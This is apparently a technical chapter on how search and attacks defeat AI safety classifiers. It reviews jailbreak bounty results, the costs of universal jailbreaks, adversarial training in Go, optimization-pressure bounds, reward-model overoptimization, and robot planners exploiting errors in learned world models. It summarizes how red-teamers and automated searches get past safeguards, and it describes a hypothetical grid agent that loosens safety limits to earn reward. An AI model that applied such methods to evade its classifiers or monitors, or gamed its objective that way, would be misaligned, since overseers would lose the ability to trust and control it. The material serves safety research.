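Paid red-teamers attacked all four systems, this time trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The 95% intervals below are rough estimates added to their figures, and they treat failures as independent rare events.

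| System | High-risk failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (original pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

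The savings in computing are large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is much less certain. If the production system were as easy to break as the original pair, it would still do at least this well about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems taken together, which failed 8 times in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the original pair, a result this good would happen only about 4% to 5% of the time. The new designs are therefore probably an improvement, but these counts are not enough to rank them against each other.

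The uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because attempts aren't independent. The production system's red-teamers made about 114 attempts per hour, so a person who works on one idea for 30 hours makes more than 3,000 related attempts. The number of people and ideas matters more than the number of attempts, and it is much smaller. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by replacing half the questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions with the scoring rules. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the improvement a little more convincing.

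The times to discovery are harder to interpret. Four attacks on the original pair answered all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk failures of the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the production system's only high-risk failure took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum time of the four systems, but the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

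These times also leave out everyone who failed. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system for one high-risk failure, and that total is a better guide to how much work the next one would take. But with only one failure, the same rough method gives a range from about 310 to nearly 70,000 hours. Showing that the failure rate is below one per million would take about three million attempts without a failure, or about 26,000 hours of work at the same pace.

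Even a precise rate would apply only to attackers like those in the test. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal rates are low compared with those of the injury classifier, which rejected a quarter of all harmless sentences. But the chatbot has an easier job in one respect, because most of its users never ask about anything close to a weapon. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more on chemistry questions. A robot that works beside people all day is like a chatbot asked only about chemistry, because its harmless actions are often close to ones that could injure someone.

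### Expert hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures robustness by how long an expert takes to find the next failure. The Institute is a government body that attacks AI companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. It compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

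Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the improvement was uneven. On one model, an expert needed five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. More capable models were hardly any harder to attack, as differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success. The Institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defenses matters most.

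Other researchers have put a price in dollars on the next failure. For Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a jailbreak is universal if it works on at least 75% of the dangerous requests in one field. They imagine an attacker who draws ready-made candidates at random from a pool, tries each on 8 requests, and tests the promising ones on 103. Leaving out a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is

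$$\text{cost} \approx \bar{c}\,\big[\,8 + \bar{s}\,(103-8)\,\big]\cdot\frac{1}{\bar{w}}$$

where c̄ is the average price of a request, s̄ the share of candidates that pass the first test, and w̄ the average chance that a candidate passes both. This is the c/p from above, with c now the cost of testing one candidate. The quick first test saves the attacker a lot. In one field, it reduced the estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102.

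In July 2026, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak across all fields was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of 1,000 random candidates succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues could give only a lower bound of $14,200. The ranking is informative because the cost differed by a factor of more than 50 between models on sale at the same time. But the dollar amounts depend on who is searching. Of the candidates an experienced red-teamer chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. A better way of proposing candidates can therefore make an attack much cheaper even if the classifier doesn't change.

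The $14,200 bound also doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because the leaderboard excludes them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), an automated search costing about $330 broke Constitutional Classifiers after more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one full success. The $330 doesn't include the months of research behind the search, and the leaderboard tested newer models. Still, a price based on human attackers or random candidates may be a poor guide to the cost of an adaptive search, such as a planner using the cross-entropy method.

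### Larger models and longer reasoning

Making a classifier larger does not always make it harder to attack, so developers can't rely on growth in model size to increase the effort an attack takes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters. When the task was classifying movie reviews, an attack that nearly always fooled the smallest model fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. But when the task was detecting spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool.

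Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing to reach a given level of robustness. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, larger classifiers and more training data also improved resistance to jailbreaks.

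Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let D be the computing that the developers spend on adversarial training, and A the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, the results roughly followed

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, developers who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. At s = 1, the two sides would keep pace. Larger models started from a better position, so if the pattern continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually cost more than defending it. This is an extrapolation from fairly small models. The balance also got worse for the developers when the attack differed from the one in training, and against a sufficiently different attack, training helped no model size reliably.

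Developers can also use more computing power when the model is in use, by letting it reason longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, without adversarially training them for the tasks. Attackers tried, for instance, to make the models answer an arithmetic problem incorrectly. As the models reasoned longer, the attacks' success rate often fell toward zero.

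More reasoning worked when everyone could agree on what counted as a failure. It was less reliable against requests for harmful advice, where even people often disagreed and attackers kept finding versions that didn't clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't make a vague law clear. Most of the injury classifier's misses on random snippets were similarly ambiguous cases.

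Wu, Xiang and colleagues later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but that it made models less robust when attackers could see the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when training had already made the model fairly robust. Extra reasoning therefore seems to add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

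A robot has time for very little of this reasoning. One of the robot arm's episodes involves about 430,000 predicted futures, so a classifier that reasoned about each for one second would need five days.

### Nine rounds of adversarial training in Go

The board game Go should be one of the easiest places to build a robust system. The best programs play far better than any human, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and every game has a clear winner, so the labels are unambiguous.

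In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to play against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games, although it is generally so weak at Go that amateurs can beat it. KataGo's developer then added positions based on the adversary's strategy to the program's training. The original adversary lost all 400 games in one test against a retrained version, but it started winning again after some further training.

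In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this cycle nine times. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. To stay strong in ordinary games, KataGo played only 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against.

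After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo still lost to new adversaries. One more round produced an adversary that won 90% of its games, using 26% of the computing that had gone into the defended program. Another adversary, which was not part of the nine rounds, won 81% of its games using less than 5% of that computing. Nearly all the successful adversaries used variations of one trap, which people easily learn to avoid. KataGo had learned to handle the versions it had seen, but not the trap in general.

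The researchers also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's vulnerability came from its design. An adversary beat the new program in 78% of games.

More search during play, a Go program's version of longer reasoning, helped KataGo against some adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move won only 4% when it examined 4,096. But the adversary from the final round still won 42% when KataGo examined 65,536.

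These results are somewhat encouraging. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, while training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo. This suggests that the defense was limited by a lack of varied attacks to learn from, so a faster way of finding them might change the outcome. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, but nobody seems to have published a successful attempt since.

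Go is a closer comparison than the chatbot bounties for a safety classifier in front of a planner, because the Go adversary could query a frozen opponent without limit and nobody could ban it. The comparison is still imperfect. A Go adversary trains for hundreds of days of processor time solely to beat its opponent, while a warehouse planner searches briefly for a fast delivery and exploits a classifier's miss only if that helps it deliver faster. A classifier also has a simpler task than a Go program, which must avoid serious mistakes through a whole game.

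### What the price of an attempt assumes

The chatbot figures are for human attackers who spend time, if not money, on their attempts and whom the company can block. The UK AI Security Institute ran its automated search from accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that so many refusals would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. It recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each request alone.

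That advice is hard to apply to a planner, because in a busy aisle the classifier may refuse hundreds of candidate plans in every round of normal planning. Stopping the robot when refusals became unusually frequent would not catch the most dangerous cases. Each new round samples around plans that the classifier has already passed, so refusals tend to fall as the search settles on an unsafe plan that the classifier misses.

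Planning also removes the limit on queries. Red-teamers needed 1,736 hours to make 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system, while the robot arm's planner evaluates more than twice that many futures in one short episode. At five failures per million, that would mean about two failures per episode. The rate for a robot could be far lower, because most sampled movements are nothing like a skilled attack. Still, a failure rate low enough for a chatbot attacked by a few hundred people may be too high for a robot that plans for an afternoon.

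The hours people need to find a classifier's failure are a poor guide to how hard it is for a planner to find. People get bored, reuse tricks that have worked and stop when the money no longer seems worth it. A planner does none of this, but it also can't invent a clever disguise. In its first round of sampling, it may find a failure that an expert would need 30 hours to think of, yet never come near one that the expert finds in minutes.

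A red-teamer who fools the classifier reports the failure, and the company can repair the classifier for the price of a bounty. When a planner finds a harmful plan that the classifier misses, it outputs that plan as a good one. The developers may not discover the error until the robot hurts someone, unless they search for such plans beforehand and retrain the classifier on them.

One of the missing limits is fairly easy to restore. A fast classifier could score all 430,000 futures, as the probe does for chatbot traffic, while a slower and stronger one checked only the plan the robot was about to carry out. With ten plans per episode, the strong classifier would run only ten times, so it could take much longer on each plan. This works only if the robot stops when the strong classifier rejects a plan. If the robot keeps searching until a plan passes, the strong classifier becomes part of the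 search too.

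## Optimization pressure: how search multiplies a small error rate

Optimization pressure measures how strongly a search favors some plans over others, compared with drawing one plan at random. If the search is simple enough, a developer can use this measure to calculate, from the classifier's miss rate on random plans, an upper bound on how often the planner will choose a harmful plan that the classifier missed.

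### The largest ratio and the average

Let D(x) be the probability that one random draw produces case x, and S(x) the probability that the search ends on x. D is the base distribution. The strictest measure of pressure is the largest factor by which the search raises any case's probability:

$$R = \max_x \frac{S(x)}{D(x)}$$

If harmful cases that the classifier misses make up a share p of the base distribution, the search ends on one with probability at most Rp, because it makes none of them more than R times as likely. The developer can use this bound without knowing which cases the classifier misses.

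A more common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the same ratio over the search's results:

$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D) = \sum_x S(x)\,\log\frac{S(x)}{D(x)}$$

The KL divergence is never larger than log R, but it can be much smaller. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when a rare failure becomes far more likely, so a limit on it protects poorly against such failures. Suppose a failure has a base rate of one in 10 billion. If R is 2.7, the search can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in 10 billion, and its KL divergence is at most about 1. But another search with a KL divergence of 1 could end on the failure about 5% of the time, if it behaved normally the rest of the time.

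### The best of N draws

The simplest search draws N cases independently from D and keeps the one with the highest score. It can end on a missed harmful case only if at least one of the draws was such a case, so

$$P(\text{missed harmful case}) \le 1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

The same argument works for any single case, so R is at most N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula that also gives this bound. If a random draw scores no higher than a given case with probability a, and strictly lower with probability b, that case wins with probability a^N − b^N. This is at most N(a − b), and a − b is the case's base probability.

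The KL divergence takes one more step. Rank all possible cases by score and let u be the winner's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range, while the best of N has density Nu^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Researchers often used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, which is accurate when the same case rarely comes up twice among the N draws. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

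For 9,000 draws, the formula gives 8.1, which corresponds to a typical increase of about 3,300-fold. The largest possible increase is 9,000-fold, and a safety argument must be based on that larger figure.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio by design. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 10%. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

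The top fraction has a total probability of q under D. To turn it into a distribution of its own, the quantilizer divides each action's probability by q:

$$S(x) \le \frac{D(x)}{q}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{missed harmful case}) \le \frac{p}{q}$$

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that also covers the action at the boundary. With q = 1/N, the bound equals the best-of-N bound. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times that of the base distribution, and no other strategy with the same guarantee does better.

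The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and it weakens quickly over repeated decisions. If a robot chooses ten actions, each from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become up to 10 billion times more likely than under the base distribution. The warehouse robot replans after every few movements, so each search starts from a situation that earlier searches helped to create.

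Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games where the score was a poor stand-in for the real goal. In one, a pinball program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers achieved the real goal better than fully optimized programs in all three games. But limiting the optimization pressure also limits what the search can gain. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two.

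### Two misses in 100,033

Suppose a classifier misses 2 harmful cases per 100,033 random proposals, as Redwood's final classifier did on fan fiction, and a planner considers 9,000 candidates, 300 in each of 30 rounds. If all 9,000 were independent draws from the same distribution, the bound would be

$$Np = 9{,}000 \times \frac{2}{100{,}033} \approx 0.18$$

The chance that at least one missed harmful candidate appears is slightly lower, about 16%. Search turns an error rate of 0.002% into a risk of up to one in six for each plan. The robot arm's planner considers 61,440 candidates for its first plan, and at that number the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

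To keep the bound at one in a million with 9,000 candidates, the developers need a miss rate of about one in 9 billion. They could try to confirm this by labeling random cases. If n cases contain no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so they would need about 27 billion labeled cases with no failures. An overseer who labeled one case per second would take about 850 years.

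These figures are only illustrative. The misses were on sentences of fan fiction, and nobody knows whether a classifier of robot plans would miss more or fewer. Two misses are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the true bound could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.65. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which the planner always chooses a missed harmful candidate when one appears. If that candidate's score were unrelated to the classifier's mistake, the planner would choose it no more often than any other candidate, and the risk would stay at 0.002%.

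### Searches that learn from their finds

The assumption of independent draws fails for the cross-entropy method because only its first round samples from the original distribution. The miss rate measured on random plans therefore doesn't apply to later rounds.

Statisticians use a similar procedure, called multilevel splitting, to reach rare events on purpose. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply it to the internal activations of small language models. To break one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones, they discard the candidates that score below a threshold, copy the rest, vary the copies, then raise the threshold and repeat.

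A planner that keeps the best 20 of 300 candidates selects the top fifteenth in each round. If the new candidates resembled the survivors closely enough, eight rounds would bring the search to the top one in 2.6 billion of the original distribution, using 2,400 candidates instead of the billions that independent draws would take. The cross-entropy method only approximates this, because it draws new candidates using just the survivors' average and spread. If plans get faster as they pass closer to a kneeling worker, the search can approach a dangerous shortcut step by step. But if the only dangerous plan the classifier misses has no high-scoring plans near it, resampling may lead the search away from it.

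When a search follows gradients, the optimization pressure no longer depends on the number of candidates. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used gradients to search for text that would score highly on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The search ran for 1,000 steps and took at most a few hours. The base language model would produce the best text it found about once in 10^582 attempts, far too rarely for independent sampling to find it in practice.

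### A veto is still under pressure

A classifier used only as a veto is under less optimization pressure, because the planner gains nothing from a lower injury score. But the planner will still favor harmful plans that the classifier misses if they are faster than the safe ones.

For example, suppose that 2 in 100,000 passing plans are harmful and that the planner picks at random from the fastest one in 9,000. Speeds follow the same bell curve for both kinds of plan, except that the missed harmful plans are faster on average. The result depends on how much faster they are, measured in standard deviations:

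| Speed advantage of missed harmful plans | Increase over the base rate | Chance of choosing one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1-fold | 0.002% |
| 1 standard deviation | 32-fold | 0.06% |
| 2 standard deviations | about 400-fold | 0.8% |
| 3 standard deviations | about 2,200-fold | 4% |
| Faster than every safe plan | 9,000-fold | 18% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. If the harmful plans were one standard deviation slower, the same search would make them about 80 times rarer than in random sampling.

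In a warehouse, harmful plans will often be faster, because slowing down for people takes time. Developers add a veto mainly where the goal and safety conflict, and there a harmful plan that the veto misses is likely to score better on the goal than the safe plans.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection also makes the chosen plan look better than it is. Even if each estimate is unbiased before the selection, the plan with the highest estimate probably had a favorable error. Suppose three plans are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 on average. With 9,000 such plans, it will be about 3.8. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

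One proposed correction is to move each estimate toward the value one would expect before seeing it. For instance, if true values vary as much as the errors do, a plan that scores 4 above the average is probably worth only about 2 above it. This works when the developers know how large the errors are. In a wide search, the winning plan may well come from a region where the errors are larger than they assumed, and the correction is then too small.

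A low average error on test data therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose a grader is right about all plans except one in a million, which are worthless but get the top score. Its average error is tiny, but a planner that finds the highest score will choose one of those plans. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low test error does guarantee low regret, meaning that the result is only slightly worse than the best possible. But for any fixed error, however low, there are realistic data distributions on which regret can still be high. How low the error must be depends on how rarely the test data include the plans that the optimizer ends up choosing.

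### Reward models pushed too far

The best-known measurements of this effect come from reward models for chatbots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized answers against the smaller models, and checked what happened to the gold score. For the best of N, the gain in gold score roughly followed

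$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where α and β depend on the smaller model. The gain rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the smaller model's own score continues to rise. By this formula, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than the best of N, both to improve the answers and to spoil them.

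How much pressure a reward model can take also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, again labeled by a larger model, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

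$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Optimizing beyond a KL divergence of about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. Ignoring constants, doubling this limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 300,000 to 90 billion. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, since a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest model. But growth in proportion to M, or even to its square root, fit much worse.

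Both experiments measured average quality, which rare disasters barely affect. Well before average reward peaks, a planner could already be choosing too many harmful plans that the classifier missed, so the peak is not a safe stopping point.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agent that acts at random is useless but harmless, while a very capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong objective causes a catastrophe. The paper imagines a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. To avoid the catastrophe, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under moderate optimization pressure, however, an objective that contains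 very little of this information can still do better than random behavior.

The result depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the result still holds. Their argument is plausible for open-ended tasks but weaker for a warehouse classifier, because a single rule against touching people covers a vast number of outcomes.

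### When a KL limit fails

Chatbot developers commonly limit over-optimization by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues showed that this can fail completely if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows.

If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², errors above 1,000 occur once in a million cases. A policy that produces such errors once in a thousand cases raises its average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.006. With errors above a million, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.00001. A policy can therefore reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, even if its real usefulness does not improve.

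If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the results instead. Kwa and colleagues found that the two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

A classifier's score is bounded between 0 and 1, so it can't have heavy tails. This bound rules out unlimited gains, but KL limits are still weak against rare failures, because a planner can choose a plan with a tiny base rate far too often without exceeding a modest limit. The planner's estimate of its progress has no such bound. If the world model occasionally predicts an absurdly fast delivery, one such error can outweigh thousands of accurate predictions.

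### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Labeling 27 billion cases is impossible, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate very low failure rates from far fewer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce particular words on random input. They chose words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran each model about 4 billion times.

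The better approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the rare output more common. It weights each occurrence by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, so the extra occurrences don't inflate the estimate. The other approach doesn't require finding any examples of the rare output. It splits each of the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them across samples, which turns about 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones.

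Importance sampling, like red-teaming, has to find failures before it can count them. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower such an estimate amounts to adversarial training. The second approach was less accurate in their tests, but they remain interested in it because it could work where the search for failures doesn't.

Parulekar and Liu later found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. Multilevel splitting avoided many of these zeros and was usually more accurate than recombining activations. But recombining activations tended to overestimate, which is the better error for a safety check, so it could score better when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates.

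A third method extrapolates from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of several hundred queries would get a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries. In 86% of their forecasts about misuse, they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten. A warehouse developer could similarly use the injury scores of known harmful plans to extrapolate how often such a score would fall below the threshold. This would miss failures that don't follow the trend, such as the classifier mistaking a kneeling worker for a box.

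All these methods need a fixed distribution of cases, which a planner's search doesn't provide. Jones and colleagues, for example, assume that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. Wu and Hilton's method also needs a program that can detect the failure, and no program can reliably identify which plans would hurt someone.

A developer can avoid some of this by running the whole search many times and treating each finished plan as one random draw. This removes the multiplication by N, because the sample already includes the effect of the search. Showing that fewer than one finished plan in a million is harmful would take about 3 million labeled plans without a failure, instead of 27 billion. The result would hold only for that planner with the same settings in similar situations, so a longer search would require a new test.

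## The planner as an adversary: what search finds in learned world models

Red-teamers try to fool a safety classifier, but a planner can fool it unintentionally while searching for a way to deliver a box. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety describes attackers by their objective, access, knowledge and budget, where the budget includes the number of queries and any requirement that the attack be physically possible. A planner has no harmful objective, but describing it in the same terms helps identify which red-teaming results apply to it.

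### Planner and red-teamer compared

Redwood's contractors could see the scores of the classifier they attacked and which words to change. A planner that uses a classifier only as a veto gets much less information, just a pass or a refusal for each candidate. But a planner that follows gradients gets more information than the contractors did, because the gradient shows how to change every action at once to lower the score.

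A planner makes up for poor access by querying many times, as the comparison with Anthropic's red-teamers showed. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, a single search scored 9,000 predicted futures, 300 in each of 30 rounds.

A red-teamer and a planner differ most in what they search for. A red-teamer looks for a miss, checks that the case is really harmful, and stops after finding one, while a planner searches for a fast delivery and finds misses only when they lie on or near a fast plan. Red-teaming can therefore overstate the danger by finding misses that no fast plan would reach. It can also understate the danger if red-teamers favor mild cases. Redwood's contractors mostly wrote borderline injuries because those were the easiest way to get a low score. A planner has no such preference, so if the fastest route that passes the classifier goes over a worker's legs, the search will favor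 it as readily as one that goes over a glove.

The contractors could type any sentence, while a planner can propose only movements that the robot's motors can carry out. The world model's predictions about those movements can still be wrong. For example, the motors can drive the robot toward a gap that is too narrow, and the world model may predict that the robot will get through.

### Three errors that a search can exploit

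A dangerous plan can get past the safety check in the warehouse for three different reasons.

The world model may predict the wrong future. Suppose it learned mostly from trips with light boxes, and the robot now carries a heavy one toward a crossing where a worker is walking. The model predicts that the robot will stop in time. The classifier correctly marks that predicted stop as safe, but the real robot slides into the worker.

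The classifier may mislabel a future that the world model predicted correctly. For example, the predicted state might show the robot driving over the spot where a worker is kneeling, but the classifier labels the worker as a box.

Or the developers may never have specified the harm. If they labeled only collisions between the robot and people, the classifier will pass a plan that saves time by leaving a pallet across the fire exit, even though both learned models work as trained.

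Redwood's kind of adversarial training helps correct wrong labels. It does little about the world model's wrong predictions, because in those cases the classifier correctly judges the future it is shown. Unspecified harms also remain, since red-teamers and overseers who work from the same definition as the classifier will approve the blocked exit too. Redwood's injury classifier judged finished text, so it had no prediction step that could go wrong. The time contractors needed to defeat it therefore measures only part of what a planner can exploit.

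Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest part of the system that went wrong, and warn that a collision alone doesn't identify that part. Developers who keep good records can often find it by running the classifier again on the state that the robot actually reached:

- If the classifier now refuses, the prediction was wrong.
- If it still passes the state, and an overseer who follows the written definition calls it harmful, the label was wrong.
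- If the overseer also passes it and someone was hurt anyway, the definition was incomplete.

If the latent state leaves out the worker altogether, this procedure wrongly attributes the failure to the classifier, which received no information about the worker.

### An early warning from a chemical reactor

Researchers had noticed planners exploiting wrong predictions well before the current generation of world models. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In one example, a network learned to predict the behavior of a benchmark chemical reactor, and a planner searched for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan worked in the network's predictions, but when the researchers ran it, the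 reactor behaved very differently and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

That planner followed gradients, and Boney and colleagues found the cross-entropy method (CEM) less prone to the problem. On a simulated running robot, planning with gradients failed completely. CEM worked, but penalizing plans unlike those in the training data still raised its average score from about 11,000 to 13,000. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, neither planner noticeably exploited the model. They concluded that the danger is greatest when a plan has many numbers to adjust and the optimizer is efficient.

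Tian and colleagues note that later papers on latent world models also described CEM as comparatively robust to model error. This is plausibly because resampling tends to move the search away from errors that favor only one exact sequence of actions, though not from errors that favor a whole region of similar plans.

### More search, worse plans

Tian and colleagues tested CEM's reputation by carrying out its plan after every round of the search, instead of only at the end. They used world models released by other groups and began with three simulated tasks. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent must get through a door between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm must move a cube to a target.

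The planner receives an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into a latent state. Each plan has 25 actions, and the world model predicts one latent state for every five actions. The predicted cost of a plan is the distance between its last predicted state and the goal's latent state. Its true cost is the same distance, but measured from the image the simulator produces when the agent carries out the plan.

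On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost began to rise after round 11. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended on the wrong side of the wall.

CEM had a working plan for 122 of the 148 Wall problems after at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. The other two tasks showed the same pattern more weakly, with success falling from 68% in the best round to 64% in the last on Cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

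The optimizer's curse explains most of this. In early rounds, the candidates differ a lot in quality, so choosing the lowest predicted cost mostly means choosing better plans. Later candidates are more alike, so differences in their predicted cost increasingly come from the model's error. To measure this, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall. About 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

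### Why the failures are hard to detect

The obvious remedy is to detect bad plans before carrying them out. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for this and measured each by the probability that it ranks a random failed plan as more suspicious than a random good one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, so it was nearly useless. Scores that flag unfamiliar predictions reached at most 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The search had already selected for predictions that look like reaching the goal. On Wall, all but one of the failed plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be, so a safety classifier checking those states would have had nothing unusual to detect.

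Some of the failed plans used larger actions than any in the training data, so another remedy is to forbid such actions. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 52%, but CEM still lost 37% of the problems it had solved. On Cube, only 3% of actions were outside the training range, and forbidding them left the losses unchanged at 16%. The individual movements on Cube were ordinary, but the model mispredicted their combination. A speed limit on a warehouse robot would have the same weakness, because a series of slow movements can also lead to a collision that the model fails to predict.

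### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check, the repair that Tian and colleagues propose, tests whether a plan's actions fit its predicted future. This is possible because a plan, unlike an adversarial image, comes with the actions that supposedly cause that future.

1. Before planning, the developers train a small network on recorded data. It receives two consecutive latent states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them.
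2. During planning, the world model predicts the latent states for each candidate as usual.
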